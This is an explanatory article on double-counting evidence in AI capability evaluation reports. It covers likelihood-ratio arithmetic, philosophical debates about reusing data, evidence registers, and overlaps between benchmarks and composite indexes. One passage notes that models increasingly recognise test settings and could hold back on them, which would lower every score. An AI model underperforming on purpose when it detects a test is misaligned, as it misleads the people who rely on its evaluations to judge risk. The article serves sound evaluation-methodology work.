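# Avoiding double-counting of evidence in AI capability evaluation reports

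## What it means to count evidence twice in a capability report

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, to inform a judgement about risk. A developer might give a new model computer systems to break into, or laboratory protocols with mistakes to find, and record how often it succeeds. Many evaluations use benchmarks, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as standardised tests for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Developers and outside evaluators publish their results and conclusions in model reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, uses that term for both the system card that accompanies a new model and the risk report in which a developer assesses how dangerous it thinks its models are. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, according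 to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026).

Decisions depend on capability reports because developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the policies require stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. That year, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

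### From scores to a conclusion about risk

Suppose a model solves 31 of 50 tasks in a biology test. The report's readers mainly want to know whether the model crosses the capability threshold, and answering that from a 62% score takes several steps.

An evaluator must first take the score to represent a capability. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, that this step is an inference, although evaluators often present it as a measurement. Averaging the answers, for instance, assumes that all the questions are equally informative about the capability. Evaluators can also infer too much. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This does not show that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which also takes common sense and adaptability.

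Next, the evaluator compares the capability with the threshold and reaches a verdict on a risk hypothesis, which is a claim that results can support or undermine, such as "this model crosses the threshold". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), on the structured arguments that developers can make for a model's safety, treats the choice of capabilities and thresholds as a core difficulty in showing that a model is unable to cause some harm.

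A single test rarely settles a claim of that size, so the evaluator adds other evidence, such as another benchmark, a trial with human participants, or an outside team's findings. The evaluator then combines this evidence in the report, usually in prose ("several lines of evidence suggest") and without any arithmetic. Double-counting happens at this step, and it can make the overall conclusion wrong even when every score is correct and every inference from a score to a capability is reasonable.

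### Three forms of double-counting

Double-counting means treating one body of evidence as two or more independent bodies, which gives it too much weight. Repetition alone does no harm. A score can appear in a report's summary, results and conclusion, as long as nobody counts the three appearances as separate evidence. *Procalcitonin in Medullary Thyroid Carcinoma*, a medical review of earlier reviews, makes the same point about studies that appear in more than one review. It says this overlap is "not in itself a fault" and matters because it inflates the apparent weight of the evidence.

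**The result that suggested a hypothesis is also cited as confirming it.** A developer runs 30 sets of cybersecurity tasks on a new model as a general check. The model does far better than its predecessor on one set, about flaws in network software, and the team suspects that the model crosses the cyber threshold. Weeks later, the report states this as a hypothesis and cites the score on the network set as confirmation.

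The team has lost sight of the difference between what statisticians call exploratory and confirmatory results. An exploratory result helped to suggest or shape a hypothesis, while a confirmatory result came from testing a hypothesis that was already fixed. The labels depend on the hypothesis, so the same score can be confirmatory for the claim the evaluator set out to test and exploratory for another claim that occurred to her on reading the results. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns that presenting an exploratory finding as confirmatory, intentionally or not, produces overconfidence, because exploratory findings are more often false positives. A related fault is circular analysis, or double dipping, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data first to choose what to test and then to run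 the test.

AI evaluators are at high risk of this because they can so easily do another run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers disclose how many versions of a prompt they explored, which models they tried during development, and whether any preliminary results informed the final hypotheses. Without that last disclosure, a reader cannot tell whether a result is exploratory or confirmatory. Philosophers disagree about whether an exploratory result may also count as support for the hypothesis it suggested, but none of them thinks it should count twice.

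A report can count the same result twice by listing it under two names. For example, a developer's system card reports a model's score on 50 biology questions. An outside evaluator reviews the model and reprints that score without running its own biology test. The developer's next risk report then lists "our internal testing" and "third-party review" as two findings that agree, although both rely on the same score.

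Senn (2009), in *Overstating the evidence*, collected examples of double-counting from medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. These meta-analyses appeared in leading journals, and Senn notes that many of their authors were rightly acknowledged experts. One meta-analysis of drugs for lung disease included a trial on its own and again through a publication that pooled it with another trial. It also included both the preliminary and final reports of one study, although the final report contained the preliminary data. A model report that cites an early test of a model and then the completed test has the same structure.

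*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) measured how much double-counting can change AI rankings. It collected developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, then entered some of the benchmarks again with the same scores. When every entry had equal weight, the repeated entries moved models by an average of 1.95 places. When similar benchmarks shared weight, the average movement fell to 0.63 places.

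**Different results can share a source of error.** An evaluator runs two biology tests with no questions in common but uses the same automated grader for both. The grader gives credit for long, confident answers that a biologist would reject. The model scores well on both tests, and the report presents this as agreement between them. The results are separate, but this fault in the grader could have produced both high scores.

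*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which tries to estimate the probability that AI systems are conscious, borrows an illustration from Wittgenstein that shows the difference between a copied result and a shared error. A man who doubts a story in his newspaper learns nothing by buying a second copy to check it. If he had bought a different newspaper that took the story from the same wire service, he would have learned something, since one of the two might have caught a mistake, but less than from a newspaper with its own reporter. How much less depends on how strongly the errors are correlated, which is often hard to find out for AI tests.

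Double-counting can be easy to miss when two comparisons share only part of their data. In another of Senn's examples, a trial of antibiotics compared two long courses of treatment, given to 178 and 189 patients, with one short course given to 197. The meta-analysis entered the trial as two comparisons, with 375 and 386 patients, for a total of 761, although the trial had only 564. The 197 patients on the short course were in both comparisons, so if they happened to do unusually badly, both long courses would look good. The same problem arises in a model report when one group of human volunteers provides the baseline for two claims about the model.

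### What the error does to a probability

The damage is easiest to see with numbers, even invented ones. Start with the odds on the risk hypothesis before the result comes in, which are the prior odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Then take the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence at all. The rule for updating is a multiplication:

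posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If a model that crosses the threshold would get a certain score 80% of the time, and a model that does not would get it 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 4. Prior odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%. If the report counts the same result twice, the ratio becomes 4 × 4 = 16, the odds become 16 to 9, and the probability becomes 16/25, or 64%. The evaluator's conclusion changes from "probably not" to "probably" without any new evidence.

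Multiplying the ratios is correct when two results are independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, the first result doesn't help us predict the second. A copy is certain to match the first result whether or not the model crosses the threshold, so the copy's own ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 31%. When the same faulty grader marks two different tests, the second test's ratio will usually be between 1 and 4.

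The same calculation applies to the team with the 30 sets of cyber tasks. Its members began with a 10% probability that the model crossed the threshold, and raised it to about 31% after seeing the score on the network set. If they then start the report from 31% and update on the network score again, they arrive at 64%. The score had become old evidence, which is evidence already reflected in the current probability of a hypothesis. This mistake can happen without anyone writing down a number, and a team that has talked about a striking result for weeks may find it hard to recall what it believed beforehand.

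Double-counting can also make a model look safer than the evidence allows. A reassuring result with a ratio of 1/4 lowers the odds from 1:9 to 1:36, a probability of 2.7%. Counting it twice lowers them to 1:144, or 0.7%. The odds are wrong by a factor of four, just as they were in the jump from 31% to 64%, although the difference in percentage points is much smaller. For a catastrophic harm, underestimating the risk by a factor of four is serious.

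Many real results are weaker than these. Kaur considers using a 520-prompt benchmark to distinguish a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.77 if no harmful output appears and 1.54 if exactly one does. The table applies those ratios, and the two invented ones, to a prior of 10%.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Counted once | Counted twice |
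|---|---|---|---|
| Invented alarming score | 4 | 31% | 64% |
| One harmful output in 520 prompts | 1.54 | 15% | 21% |
| No harmful output in 520 prompts | 0.77 | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| Invented reassuring score | 1/4 | 2.7% | 0.7% |

Counting a weak result twice has little effect. But weak results are the ones evaluators are tempted to repeat many times, and each extra copy multiplies the odds again. Ten appearances of that one clean benchmark would bring the 10% down to about 0.8%.

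A shared error can produce this kind of false reassurance across a whole report. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. A model that recognises tests and holds back on them would lower every score, so a dozen low scores would count as roughly one piece of evidence. Kaur argues formally that if everything the evaluator observes passes through a single policy that the model adopts under test, that policy limits how much information the results can carry together, however many there are.

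### Errors that resemble double-counting

In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", for presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as though it had come first. HARKing often occurs together with double-counting, which overstates the amount of evidence. But a team can also double-count without HARKing, by admitting that it formed a hypothesis after seeing a score and still counting that score twice.

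Selective reporting means leaving out results that do not suit the conclusion. Senn observes that medicine has given "missing studies" much more attention than the reverse problem of finding evidence that is not there, which he considers at least as serious.

Training on test questions, also called data contamination, inflates a model's score. Double-counting can happen even when scores are uncontaminated. But when contamination affects two benchmarks, they share a source of error, and treating their results as independent evidence counts the same contamination twice.

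### Where the methods come from

No established literature treats double-counting in AI capability reports as a separate problem, but some work is closely related. Kaur calculates the weight of a single result and leaves combining several results to research on safety cases. Lin and Lin deal with model rankings, as does *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which cautions that redundant benchmarks can give too much weight to capabilities they measure repeatedly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, study what happens when language models themselves combine reports that descend from one source. They describe double counting as a long-standing failure in information fusion, the engineering field that merges readings from many sensors into one estimate.

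An evaluator therefore has to borrow ideas from other fields. Statistics distinguishes exploratory from confirmatory results, philosophers of science have debated old evidence, and information fusion deals with shared error. Medicine and public health have the longest practical experience of tracing overlapping studies, but their methods are unfinished. *Double-counting of populations in evidence synthesis in public health* reports that meta-analysts had no guidance on how to account for people who appear in more than one study. Standards for AI reporting are relevant to what a model report should disclose. The medical methods apply only by analogy, and the analogy is loose in one important respect, because two clinical trials usually enrol different patients, whereas the results in a model report may all come from one model.

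## Deciding whether a result may be used again

The team with the 30 sets of cyber tasks has a high score on the network set and formed a hypothesis from it. The team clearly may not count that score twice, but it is harder to settle whether they may count it once, as support for that hypothesis. Philosophers have argued about versions of this question since the nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell gave special weight to theories that predict surprising results, and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar".

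### The rule against reuse

The philosopher of science John Worrall writes in *Error, tests and theory confirmation* (2010) that "you can't use the same fact twice", first to construct a theory and then to support it (quoted in Robert 2011, *Error and Inference*).

A general theory may have free parameters, which are quantities whose values the theory doesn't fix. Scientists use data to set those values and arrive at a specific version of the theory. Worrall distinguishes support for the general theory from support for the specific version, as Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz explain in *Introduction*. The data used to set the values support the resulting version against other versions. They don't support the general theory, because the argument for that version already assumed the general theory.

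Steele and Werndl (2016) discuss the standard example, from astronomy, in *Model-Selection Theory*. Planets sometimes appear to reverse direction in the night sky. Astronomers refined Ptolemy's Earth-centred theory specifically to reproduce these reversals, but they follow from the basic geometry of Copernicus's theory. On Worrall's account, the reversals support Copernicus's general theory but not Ptolemy's.

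The cyber team's general hypothesis is that the model crosses the threshold in some area of hacking. The team used the score to specify that area as network software. By Worrall's rule, the score supports choosing network software over web applications if the model crosses the threshold in any area, but it doesn't support the general hypothesis itself.

The rule depends on how people used a result, not on when they obtained it. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denies that the order in which theory and evidence arrived affects the strength of support. Astronomers knew the details of Mercury's orbit before Einstein proposed general relativity, but Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, holds that the orbit can still support the theory because Einstein did not use those details to build it. An evaluator can likewise cite an old benchmark score as evidence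 for a new hypothesis if nobody used the score to form that hypothesis.

Ronald Giere defended the rule by arguing that facts built into a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting" it. Colin Howson replied that this confuses a test with its outcome, because the test could have come out differently even though the outcome is fixed once we have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives Howson's counterexample, in which someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and estimates the share of black tickets in the urn from the share in the sample. The estimate comes entirely from the data, yet the data support it very well by ordinary statistical standards.

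Worrall's argument is narrower than the slogan. In the 2006 paper he considers only deterministic theories, which entail their results, and sets aside theories that only make results more or less probable. Hypotheses about AI capabilities are of the second kind, since a capable model can fail a task and a weak one can pass by luck.

### The reply from climate science

Climate scientists have a practical version of the same dispute. Their models contain quantities that physics does not determine precisely, such as the aerosol forcing, which measures how far particles from human activity alter the Earth's radiation balance. Scientists often tune such a quantity by choosing the value that best reproduces the temperature record. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said in its fifth assessment report that scientists cannot evaluate a model on the quantities they tuned, and that closely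 related quantities provide only weak tests. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, call this the "intuitive position".

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, had already argued that the intuitive position conflicts with Bayesian reasoning, the method of updating odds by likelihood ratios. They use "double-counting" for any use of the same data both to tune a hypothesis and to support it, so in their vocabulary some double-counting is legitimate. They distinguish two kinds:

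- **Double-counting I** is using data to choose among versions of one hypothesis. A scientist compares different aerosol values within a single climate model. Worrall has no quarrel with this.
- **Double-counting II** is using the same data to favour that hypothesis over a rival as well. The temperature record helps to set the aerosol value and also counts in favour of one climate model over another. Worrall's rule forbids it.

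The second kind is proper because of how a Bayesian scores a hypothesis that has several versions. The probability of the evidence E under a general hypothesis H is an average over the versions h₁, h₂ and so on, each weighted by how plausible it was before the evidence came in:

P(E | H) = P(E | h₁) × P(h₁ | H) + P(E | h₂) × P(h₂ | H) + …

A hypothesis's score is the average fit of all its versions, weighted by how plausible each was before the evidence came in. Versions that fit badly pull the average down, so a hypothesis gains little from being flexible. A hypothesis can beat its rival because its versions fit better on average, or because the versions that fit well were more plausible to begin with. In both cases, the calculation uses the evidence only once.

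Steele and Werndl find this reasoning in published climate research. A 2002 paper by Harvey and Kaufmann used about 250 years of temperature data to compare climate models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. The best-performing versions all included both influences, which favoured that group of models. The same comparison narrowed the likely range of aerosol forcing from between 0 and −3 to between 0 and −1.5. Steele and Werndl regard both conclusions as justified.

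Worrall's answer to cases like this is that only part of the data is needed to fix the parameters and the rest provides the confirmation, so no single observation is used for both. Steele and Werndl object that splitting the data this way can discard information about the parameters.

### A model solves six tasks out of ten

In an invented example, an evaluator gives a model ten equally hard tasks. Before the test, she defines two hypotheses in writing. "Above threshold" means that the model's true success rate is 0.5 or 0.7, and "below threshold" means that it is 0.1 or 0.3. Under each hypothesis, the two rates are equally likely. The model then solves six of the ten tasks.

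If the true rate is p, the probability of exactly 6 successes is 210 × p⁶ × (1 − p)⁴, where 210 is the number of ways to pick 6 tasks from 10. The table applies this formula to the four rates, starting from a 10% probability that the model is above the threshold.

| Hypothesis | True success rate | Probability of solving 6 of 10 | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above threshold | 0.7 | 0.200 | 5% | 27% |
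| Above threshold | 0.5 | 0.205 | 5% | 28% |
| Below threshold | 0.3 | 0.037 | 45% | 45% |
| Below threshold | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 45% | 0.2% |

The average likelihood of the evidence is about 0.203 if the model is above the threshold and about 0.018 if it is below, so the likelihood ratio is about 11. This raises the probability that the model is above the threshold from 10% to 55%.

The same six successes are also evidence about the true success rate. If the model is below the threshold, they favour 0.3 over 0.1 by 267 to 1. If it is above, they hardly separate 0.5 from 0.7. This comparison of rates is double-counting I, the ratio of 11 is double-counting II, and a single update produces both. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007) make the similar point in *Rejoinder* that someone who computes both a mean and a variance from one updated distribution is describing it in two ways and has not used the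 data twice.

The error would be to multiply by 11 again. The ratio would become about 121, and the probability would rise to 93%.

### Evidence that is already in the prior

Steele and Werndl illustrate this error with a detective investigating the murder of a host at his manor house. She finds an expensive earring and strands of hair, and concludes that a rich lady who was visiting is the most likely culprit. If she then treats the same clues as further confirmation and becomes more certain, she has updated twice on the same evidence.

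Once evidence has been taken into account, it is hard to report how strong it was. *On Econometric Inference and Multiple Use of the Same Data* (Holcblat and Grønneberg, 2018) shows that such data have a probability of 1 whatever the truth may be, so they seem to support no hypothesis over another. The usual Bayesian solution is to imagine what one would have believed without the evidence, and to measure its effect from there. The detective would ask how likely she would have thought it that the lady was guilty if she had never found the earring. Worrall considers such imagined beliefs "extremely tricky" to make sense of, and Steele and Werndl admit that the approach is controversial. A team can avoid the problem by writing down a probability before the test.

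Old evidence can also affect the analysis through the choice of hypotheses. The detective never mentions the other people near the manor whom she would have suspected if she had found different clues. If she treats the remaining suspects as the only possibilities, she overstates how likely each was at the outset. According to Steele and Werndl, she can still use the clues to compare two suspects if she works out what she would have believed without that evidence, but her overall confidence in either suspect is much harder to justify. An AI team creates the same difficulty for readers when it drops a hypothesis after seeing the scores and leaves it out of the report.

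### A hypothesis invented to fit the result

Suppose the evaluator sees the result of 6 out of 10 and then proposes that the model's true success rate is exactly 0.6. Under this hypothesis the result has a probability of 0.251, higher than under any of her original four rates. The likelihood ratio against "below threshold" rises from 11 to nearly 14.

The increase is not justified, because she would have proposed 0.8 if the model had solved 8 tasks, and a perfectly fitting value for any other score. Votsis quotes Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober on the general point in *Objectivity in Confirmation*: "Accommodation is easy." The same paper reports Worrall's complaint that people can build any core idea into a theory that fits the evidence, so fit alone gives no reason to prefer one core idea to another.

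A Bayesian gives the new hypothesis the probability it deserved before the test. If the evaluator would have considered 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 equally likely for a model above the threshold, she can average over all three, which gives a ratio of about 12, close to the original 11.

The general hypothesis that the model has some fixed success rate gains even less. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance, every score from 0 to 10 has the same probability, 1/11. Six successes point towards rates near 0.6, but they were no more likely under the general hypothesis than any other score. Steele and Werndl report a similar point from Gerhard Schurz, who argues that the examples behind Worrall's rule are all cases in which a theory could fit every possible result equally well. The rule is right in those cases. "Above threshold" could not fit every result equally well, because a score of 2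 out of 10 would have produced a ratio of about 1/9 and counted heavily against it.

The cyber team can answer its question with the same arithmetic. Suppose each of its 30 sets has ten tasks, and the model solves 6 in the network set and 2 in every other set. One hypothesis is that the model is above the threshold in exactly one of the 30 areas, with each area equally likely in advance. The other is that it is below the threshold in all of them. The likelihood ratio is about 11 for the network set and about 1/9 for each of the others. The ratio for the first hypothesis over the second is the average of these 30 ratios, about 0.47. A team that started at 10% would move to 55% if it looked only at the network score, but would drop to about 5% if it used all 30 scores.

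If the model is above the threshold in one area, there is about a 78% chance that the area is network software. The scores therefore favour a specific version of the hypothesis but don't support the general one, as Worrall said would happen. The Bayesian reached this conclusion by calculation, though, and other scores would have changed it. If the model had scored 6 out of 10 on five sets, the average would have been about 1.9, slightly favouring the general hypothesis. The calculation also treats the 30 areas as separate, so a team that expects hacking skills to rise together would need a different calculation.

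A looser hypothesis can come from the data and still have good support. A standard 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 10 attempts is 0.26 to 0.88. The claim that the true rate lies in that range came from the result, just as "exactly 0.6" did. It is credible because the method produces a range that contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

### Severity and overfitting

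Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, bases her account on that kind of long-run reliability. In her view, there is good evidence for a hypothesis when it has passed a severe test. Under the definition Robert quotes, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well if it were false.

The six successes are a sound test of the claim that the model's rate is above 0.3, because a model with a true rate of 0.3 would solve fewer than 6 tasks about 95% of the time. The cyber team's search is a much weaker test, because even if the model is below the threshold in every area, with rates of 0.1 and 0.3 equally likely in each, at least one of the 30 sets will produce 6 or more successes about half the time. Reporting the best set and then forming a hypothesis about it would therefore often produce an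 alarming result for a harmless model.

Mayo (2014) therefore rejects Worrall's rule as stated. She asks whether reusing the data changes how strongly a good fit supports the hypothesis. Picking the best of 30 sets does change this, but calculating a confidence interval does not. Robert, a Bayesian statistician, criticizes her account because the second part of her definition requires knowing how the test behaves when the hypothesis is false, so it depends on specifying the alternatives just as a Bayesian calculation does. In the cyber example, the "half the time" figure came from assuming particular rates for a harmless model.

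In a 2004 paper, Hitchcock and Sober link the value of prediction to a different danger, overfitting, in which a flexible hypothesis matches accidents in the data that will not recur. An overfitted hypothesis usually predicts badly, so a successful prediction suggests that the hypothesis is not overfitted. But Steele and Werndl report that Hitchcock and Sober also see possible advantages in using the data that a hypothesis was built to fit, provided that the method guards against overfitting in some other way.

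AI evaluators can overfit during elicitation, when they use prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out a model's best performance. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts on ten tasks and keeps the best one has tuned the prompt to those tasks. Some of the improvement may be real and some may be luck, so the best score will tend to overstate how well the model would do with the same prompt on new tasks.

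Cross-validation is one way to correct for this. The evaluator picks the best prompt using nine of the ten tasks and tests it on the tenth. She repeats this until each task has been left out once, then averages the ten results. The average estimates how well her way of choosing prompts works on a task that wasn't used to make the choice. She then chooses the final prompt using all ten tasks, so as not to waste information.

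Steele and Werndl give an example with six data points and two formulas. The longer formula has three free parameters and fits the six points slightly better than the shorter one, which has two. But the longer formula does worse in cross-validation, missing the omitted points by an average of 19.0 compared with 13.8 for the shorter one, because its extra parameter had been fitting noise.

In both 2016 papers, Steele and Werndl conclude that cross-validation upholds half of the intuitive position. Each test uses a point omitted from the tuning, so data not used for tuning have a special role. But every point contributes to both the final tuning and the assessment, which the rule against using data twice would forbid.

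The Akaike information criterion, another standard method, doesn't set any data aside. It measures how well the tuned formula fits the data it was tuned on, and then adds a penalty. With n data points and p free parameters, the penalty in the version for small samples is

p/n + p(p + 1) / (n(n − p − 1))

Steele and Werndl interpret this as a penalty for having already used the data for tuning. In their example, where a lower score is better, the two formulas fit almost equally well, scoring 3.64 and 3.65. The penalty is 1.5 for the longer formula and 0.67 for the shorter one, so the shorter one scores better overall. Both methods assume that the data points are independent and come from one unchanging source. Ten near-copies of one task are not independent, so a good cross-validated score on them would be weak evidence about performance on other tasks.

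### Questions to ask before reusing a result

These accounts disagree about why reusing a result is sometimes a mistake, but each part of the disagreement raises a practical question that an evaluator can answer in a sentence or two of a model report.

**Was the rival hypothesis stated?** A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and an unstated rival can change it a great deal. In the six-of-ten example, "below threshold" did not allow for a model that had seen some of the tasks in training. If such a model would score like one above the threshold, and the evaluator gives this possibility a fifth of the probability of "below", the ratio falls from 11 to under 4. She cannot list every rival, and Steele and Werndl note how hard it is to say what evidence to expect under "none of the above", but she can say which rivals she considered. If the tasks have so little to do with the risk that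 the score is equally likely under every hypothesis, the ratio is 1 and the result should not be used even once.

**Were the alternatives fixed before the data?** This question applies to the weights as well as the rates. If the evaluator thinks a model below the threshold has a 90% chance of having the 0.3 rate, six successes give a ratio of about 6. If she puts 90% on the 0.1 rate instead, the ratio is about 53. Either choice could be reasonable before the test, but an evaluator who chooses afterwards can get almost any strength of evidence she likes. A record made before the test is therefore valuable. If none exists, she can report the range from 6 to 53 to show how much depends on the choice.

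An evaluator can check whether a result is already in the prior by asking where the prior came from. If it came from a meeting at which someone presented the result, the report can state that probability as its conclusion but should not update it on the result again. To show how much the result contributed, the team has to go back to an earlier estimate or reconstruct one, and say which it did. Partial overlap is harder to spot. For example, the prior might be based partly on an early version of the model having solved some of the same tasks, in which case part of the new result is old evidence.

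**How easily could the procedure have produced support if the hypothesis were false?** The procedure includes everything the team did to reach the claim, including the task sets it looked through and the prompts it tried. Sometimes a short calculation is enough, like the one for the 30 cyber sets. When it isn't, the team can run the same steps on an older model that everyone agrees is below the threshold, and see whether they also lead to an alarming hypothesis about that model. If they do, the original result is a reason to investigate further, and the team will need to test the original hypothesis on held-out tasks, kept unused until that hypothesis is fixed.

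## Tracing each claim to the results behind it

To tell whether she is using a result twice, an evaluator needs to know which results each claim depends on. A finished report can make this hard to see because the same test runs may appear under different names. An evidence register shows the connections in a table that lists each set of results once, alongside every claim that relies on it.

The idea comes from medicine, where researchers who write overviews (reviews of earlier reviews) often draw up a citation matrix. Each row is a study, each column is a review, and a mark in a cell means that the review included the study. In a register for a model report, the rows are sets of results and the columns are lines of evidence.

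### Building an evidence register

A team can start its register before the first test and fill it in as the work proceeds. A reviewer can also build one from a published report, leaving blanks for any missing details.

1. List every claim about risk. Copy each one word for word, because "the model does not cross the threshold" and "the model is unlikely to help a novice" may need different evidence. Under each claim, list the lines of evidence that the report offers for it.

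2. Under each line of evidence, list the test runs, task sets, graders and human baselines. A human baseline is a set of scores or completion times from people who attempted the same tasks. Include dates and version numbers, because a test can change while its name stays the same. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gave tests of AI agents 30% of the weight in its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has no category for agents and gives a quarter of the weight to "knowledge work".

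3. Merge entries that are the same data. *Comparative effects of CPAP and mandibular advancement devices in obstructive sleep apnea*, a medical overview, merged duplicate citations and spelling variants of one study but kept different studies apart. The equivalent rule for AI tests is to merge two entries if they report the same runs. If an outside team ran the developer's tasks again, its runs deserve their own row, with a note that the tasks are the same. If one entry is a fuller version of another, keep the fuller one, but check what would be lost. *Double-counting of populations in evidence synthesis in public health* points out that excluding an overlapping study can also discard people who appear in no other study.

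4. Mark each source as exploratory or confirmatory for each claim. Human baselines need a mark too. If the team looked at the experts' scores before deciding what score would count as dangerous, those scores are exploratory.

5. Record who produced each set of results and who only repeats it. Follow the citations back to a document whose authors ran the test themselves. If the trail ends before that, record the source as unknown and do not count it as independent.

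The third step takes the most judgement, because reports rarely announce that two differently named results are the same.

### Subsets and composite scores

A report can cite a benchmark and part of it as though they were two tests. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined how eight AI developers tested their models for biological risk. LAB-Bench and WMDP were two of the three most common benchmarks, and developers often used only subsections of them. One document might therefore give a score for LAB-Bench and another a score for ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about finding errors in laboratory protocols. A reader who did not know that the two overlap would take them for separate tests.

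A report that cites two scores has cited only one result if readers can calculate one score from the other. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis runs all 70 and also reports a score on a "hard subset" of 40 from the same runs. The company chose the subset by removing the 30 problems that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. For those models in those runs, readers can calculate the full score from the hard-subset score. If a model solved half of the hard problems, its full score is (30 + 20)/70, or 71%.

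HLE-Diamond is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level questions, and only partly overlaps with it. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, 272 of which include images. Artificial Analysis also runs the 2,158 text-only questions from the original, so up to 728 questions could appear in both tests. The company warns that the two scores are not directly comparable, and the overlap means they are not independent either.

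Composite scores cause the same problem on a larger scale. The Intelligence Index is a capability index, a single score for a model computed from many benchmarks. Version 5.0.1 combines nine, including HLE-Diamond and the hard subset of CritPt. Anyone who cites the index and then a high HLE-Diamond score as further evidence has counted HLE-Diamond twice, although it makes up only 10% of the index. There are also connections inside the index:

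- A test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience enters as two components, the share of correct answers and the rate at which the model avoids false ones. Both come from the same 3,000 questions.
- One AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and a test of reading long documents. Together they carry 30% of the weight, so a fault in this grader could affect nearly a third of the index.
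- Two sets of tasks that a model completes by typing commands, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, use the same software to connect the model to its tools. They carry another 25%.

Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes six indexes for particular professions, which the company publishes in addition to its Intelligence Index. The six draw on ten evaluations, including all nine in the Intelligence Index. The Legal and Economics indexes use only evaluations from those nine, so a report that says a model leads on the Intelligence, Legal and Economics indexes is mostly presenting the same results with different weights. AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks, contributes to all seven indexes. Names can also mislead, since one document calls a coding test FrontierCode 2.0 and the other calls it FrontierCode-AA 2.0.

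METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a composite measure that is harder to separate into its component results. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes about half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using a suite of 170 tasks. They took 97 from the HCAST collection and seven from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research, and wrote 66 very short tasks themselves. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still lists RE-Bench as a source of tasks in version 1.1 of the suite.

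A developer might cite a RE-Bench score and a METR time horizon as two signs that a model can do AI research, but the two measures share tasks. RE-Bench supplied seven of the tasks in METR's original suite, which was only 4% of the total but half of the long tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated all seven at eight hours, and METR (2026) later counted only 14 tasks of eight hours or more in that suite. The long tasks matter most when a strong model can already do the short ones. If the developer ran RE-Bench itself, the register should have separate rows for its runs and METR's, with a note that they share tasks.

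HCAST overlaps with the time horizon even more. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, claims that accuracy on HCAST alone predicts the trend in METR's time horizons. If so, citing a time horizon beside an HCAST score adds very little evidence.

### Results carried forward

Developers often compare a new model with its predecessor, which is sensible but brings old results into the new report. Suppose a developer tested its previous model in a trial with human novices and found that it gave them little help. Nobody has yet run a trial on the new model, but the developer argues that it probably gives little help too, because its benchmark scores are similar. That argument already relies on the earlier trial. If the developer also lists "our human trials to date" as a separate line of evidence, it counts the trial twice.

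A new version of a test can reuse much of the old one, as METR's change of task suite shows. In January 2026, METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks and added 73, for a total of 228. The two versions therefore share 155 tasks, although METR revised the definition or the estimated human time for 53 of them. Most of the new estimates fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones, but this is not an independent replication, because the two sets of tasks overlap substantially. METR explains that those intervals indicate how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks.

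METR did not retest its oldest models, so both versions of its long-run trend also share the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Both versions give a doubling time of 196 days. METR labels the reused points on its chart, but a report that says "a new test suite confirmed the doubling time" would leave out this reuse.

Evaluations of new models also reuse earlier human baselines. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and relies on estimates for the rest. An error in one of these estimates affects the results of every model that attempts the task. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in their time horizons were highly correlated between models, because an unusually easy selection of tasks raises every model's score. They are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in the time horizon of any one model.

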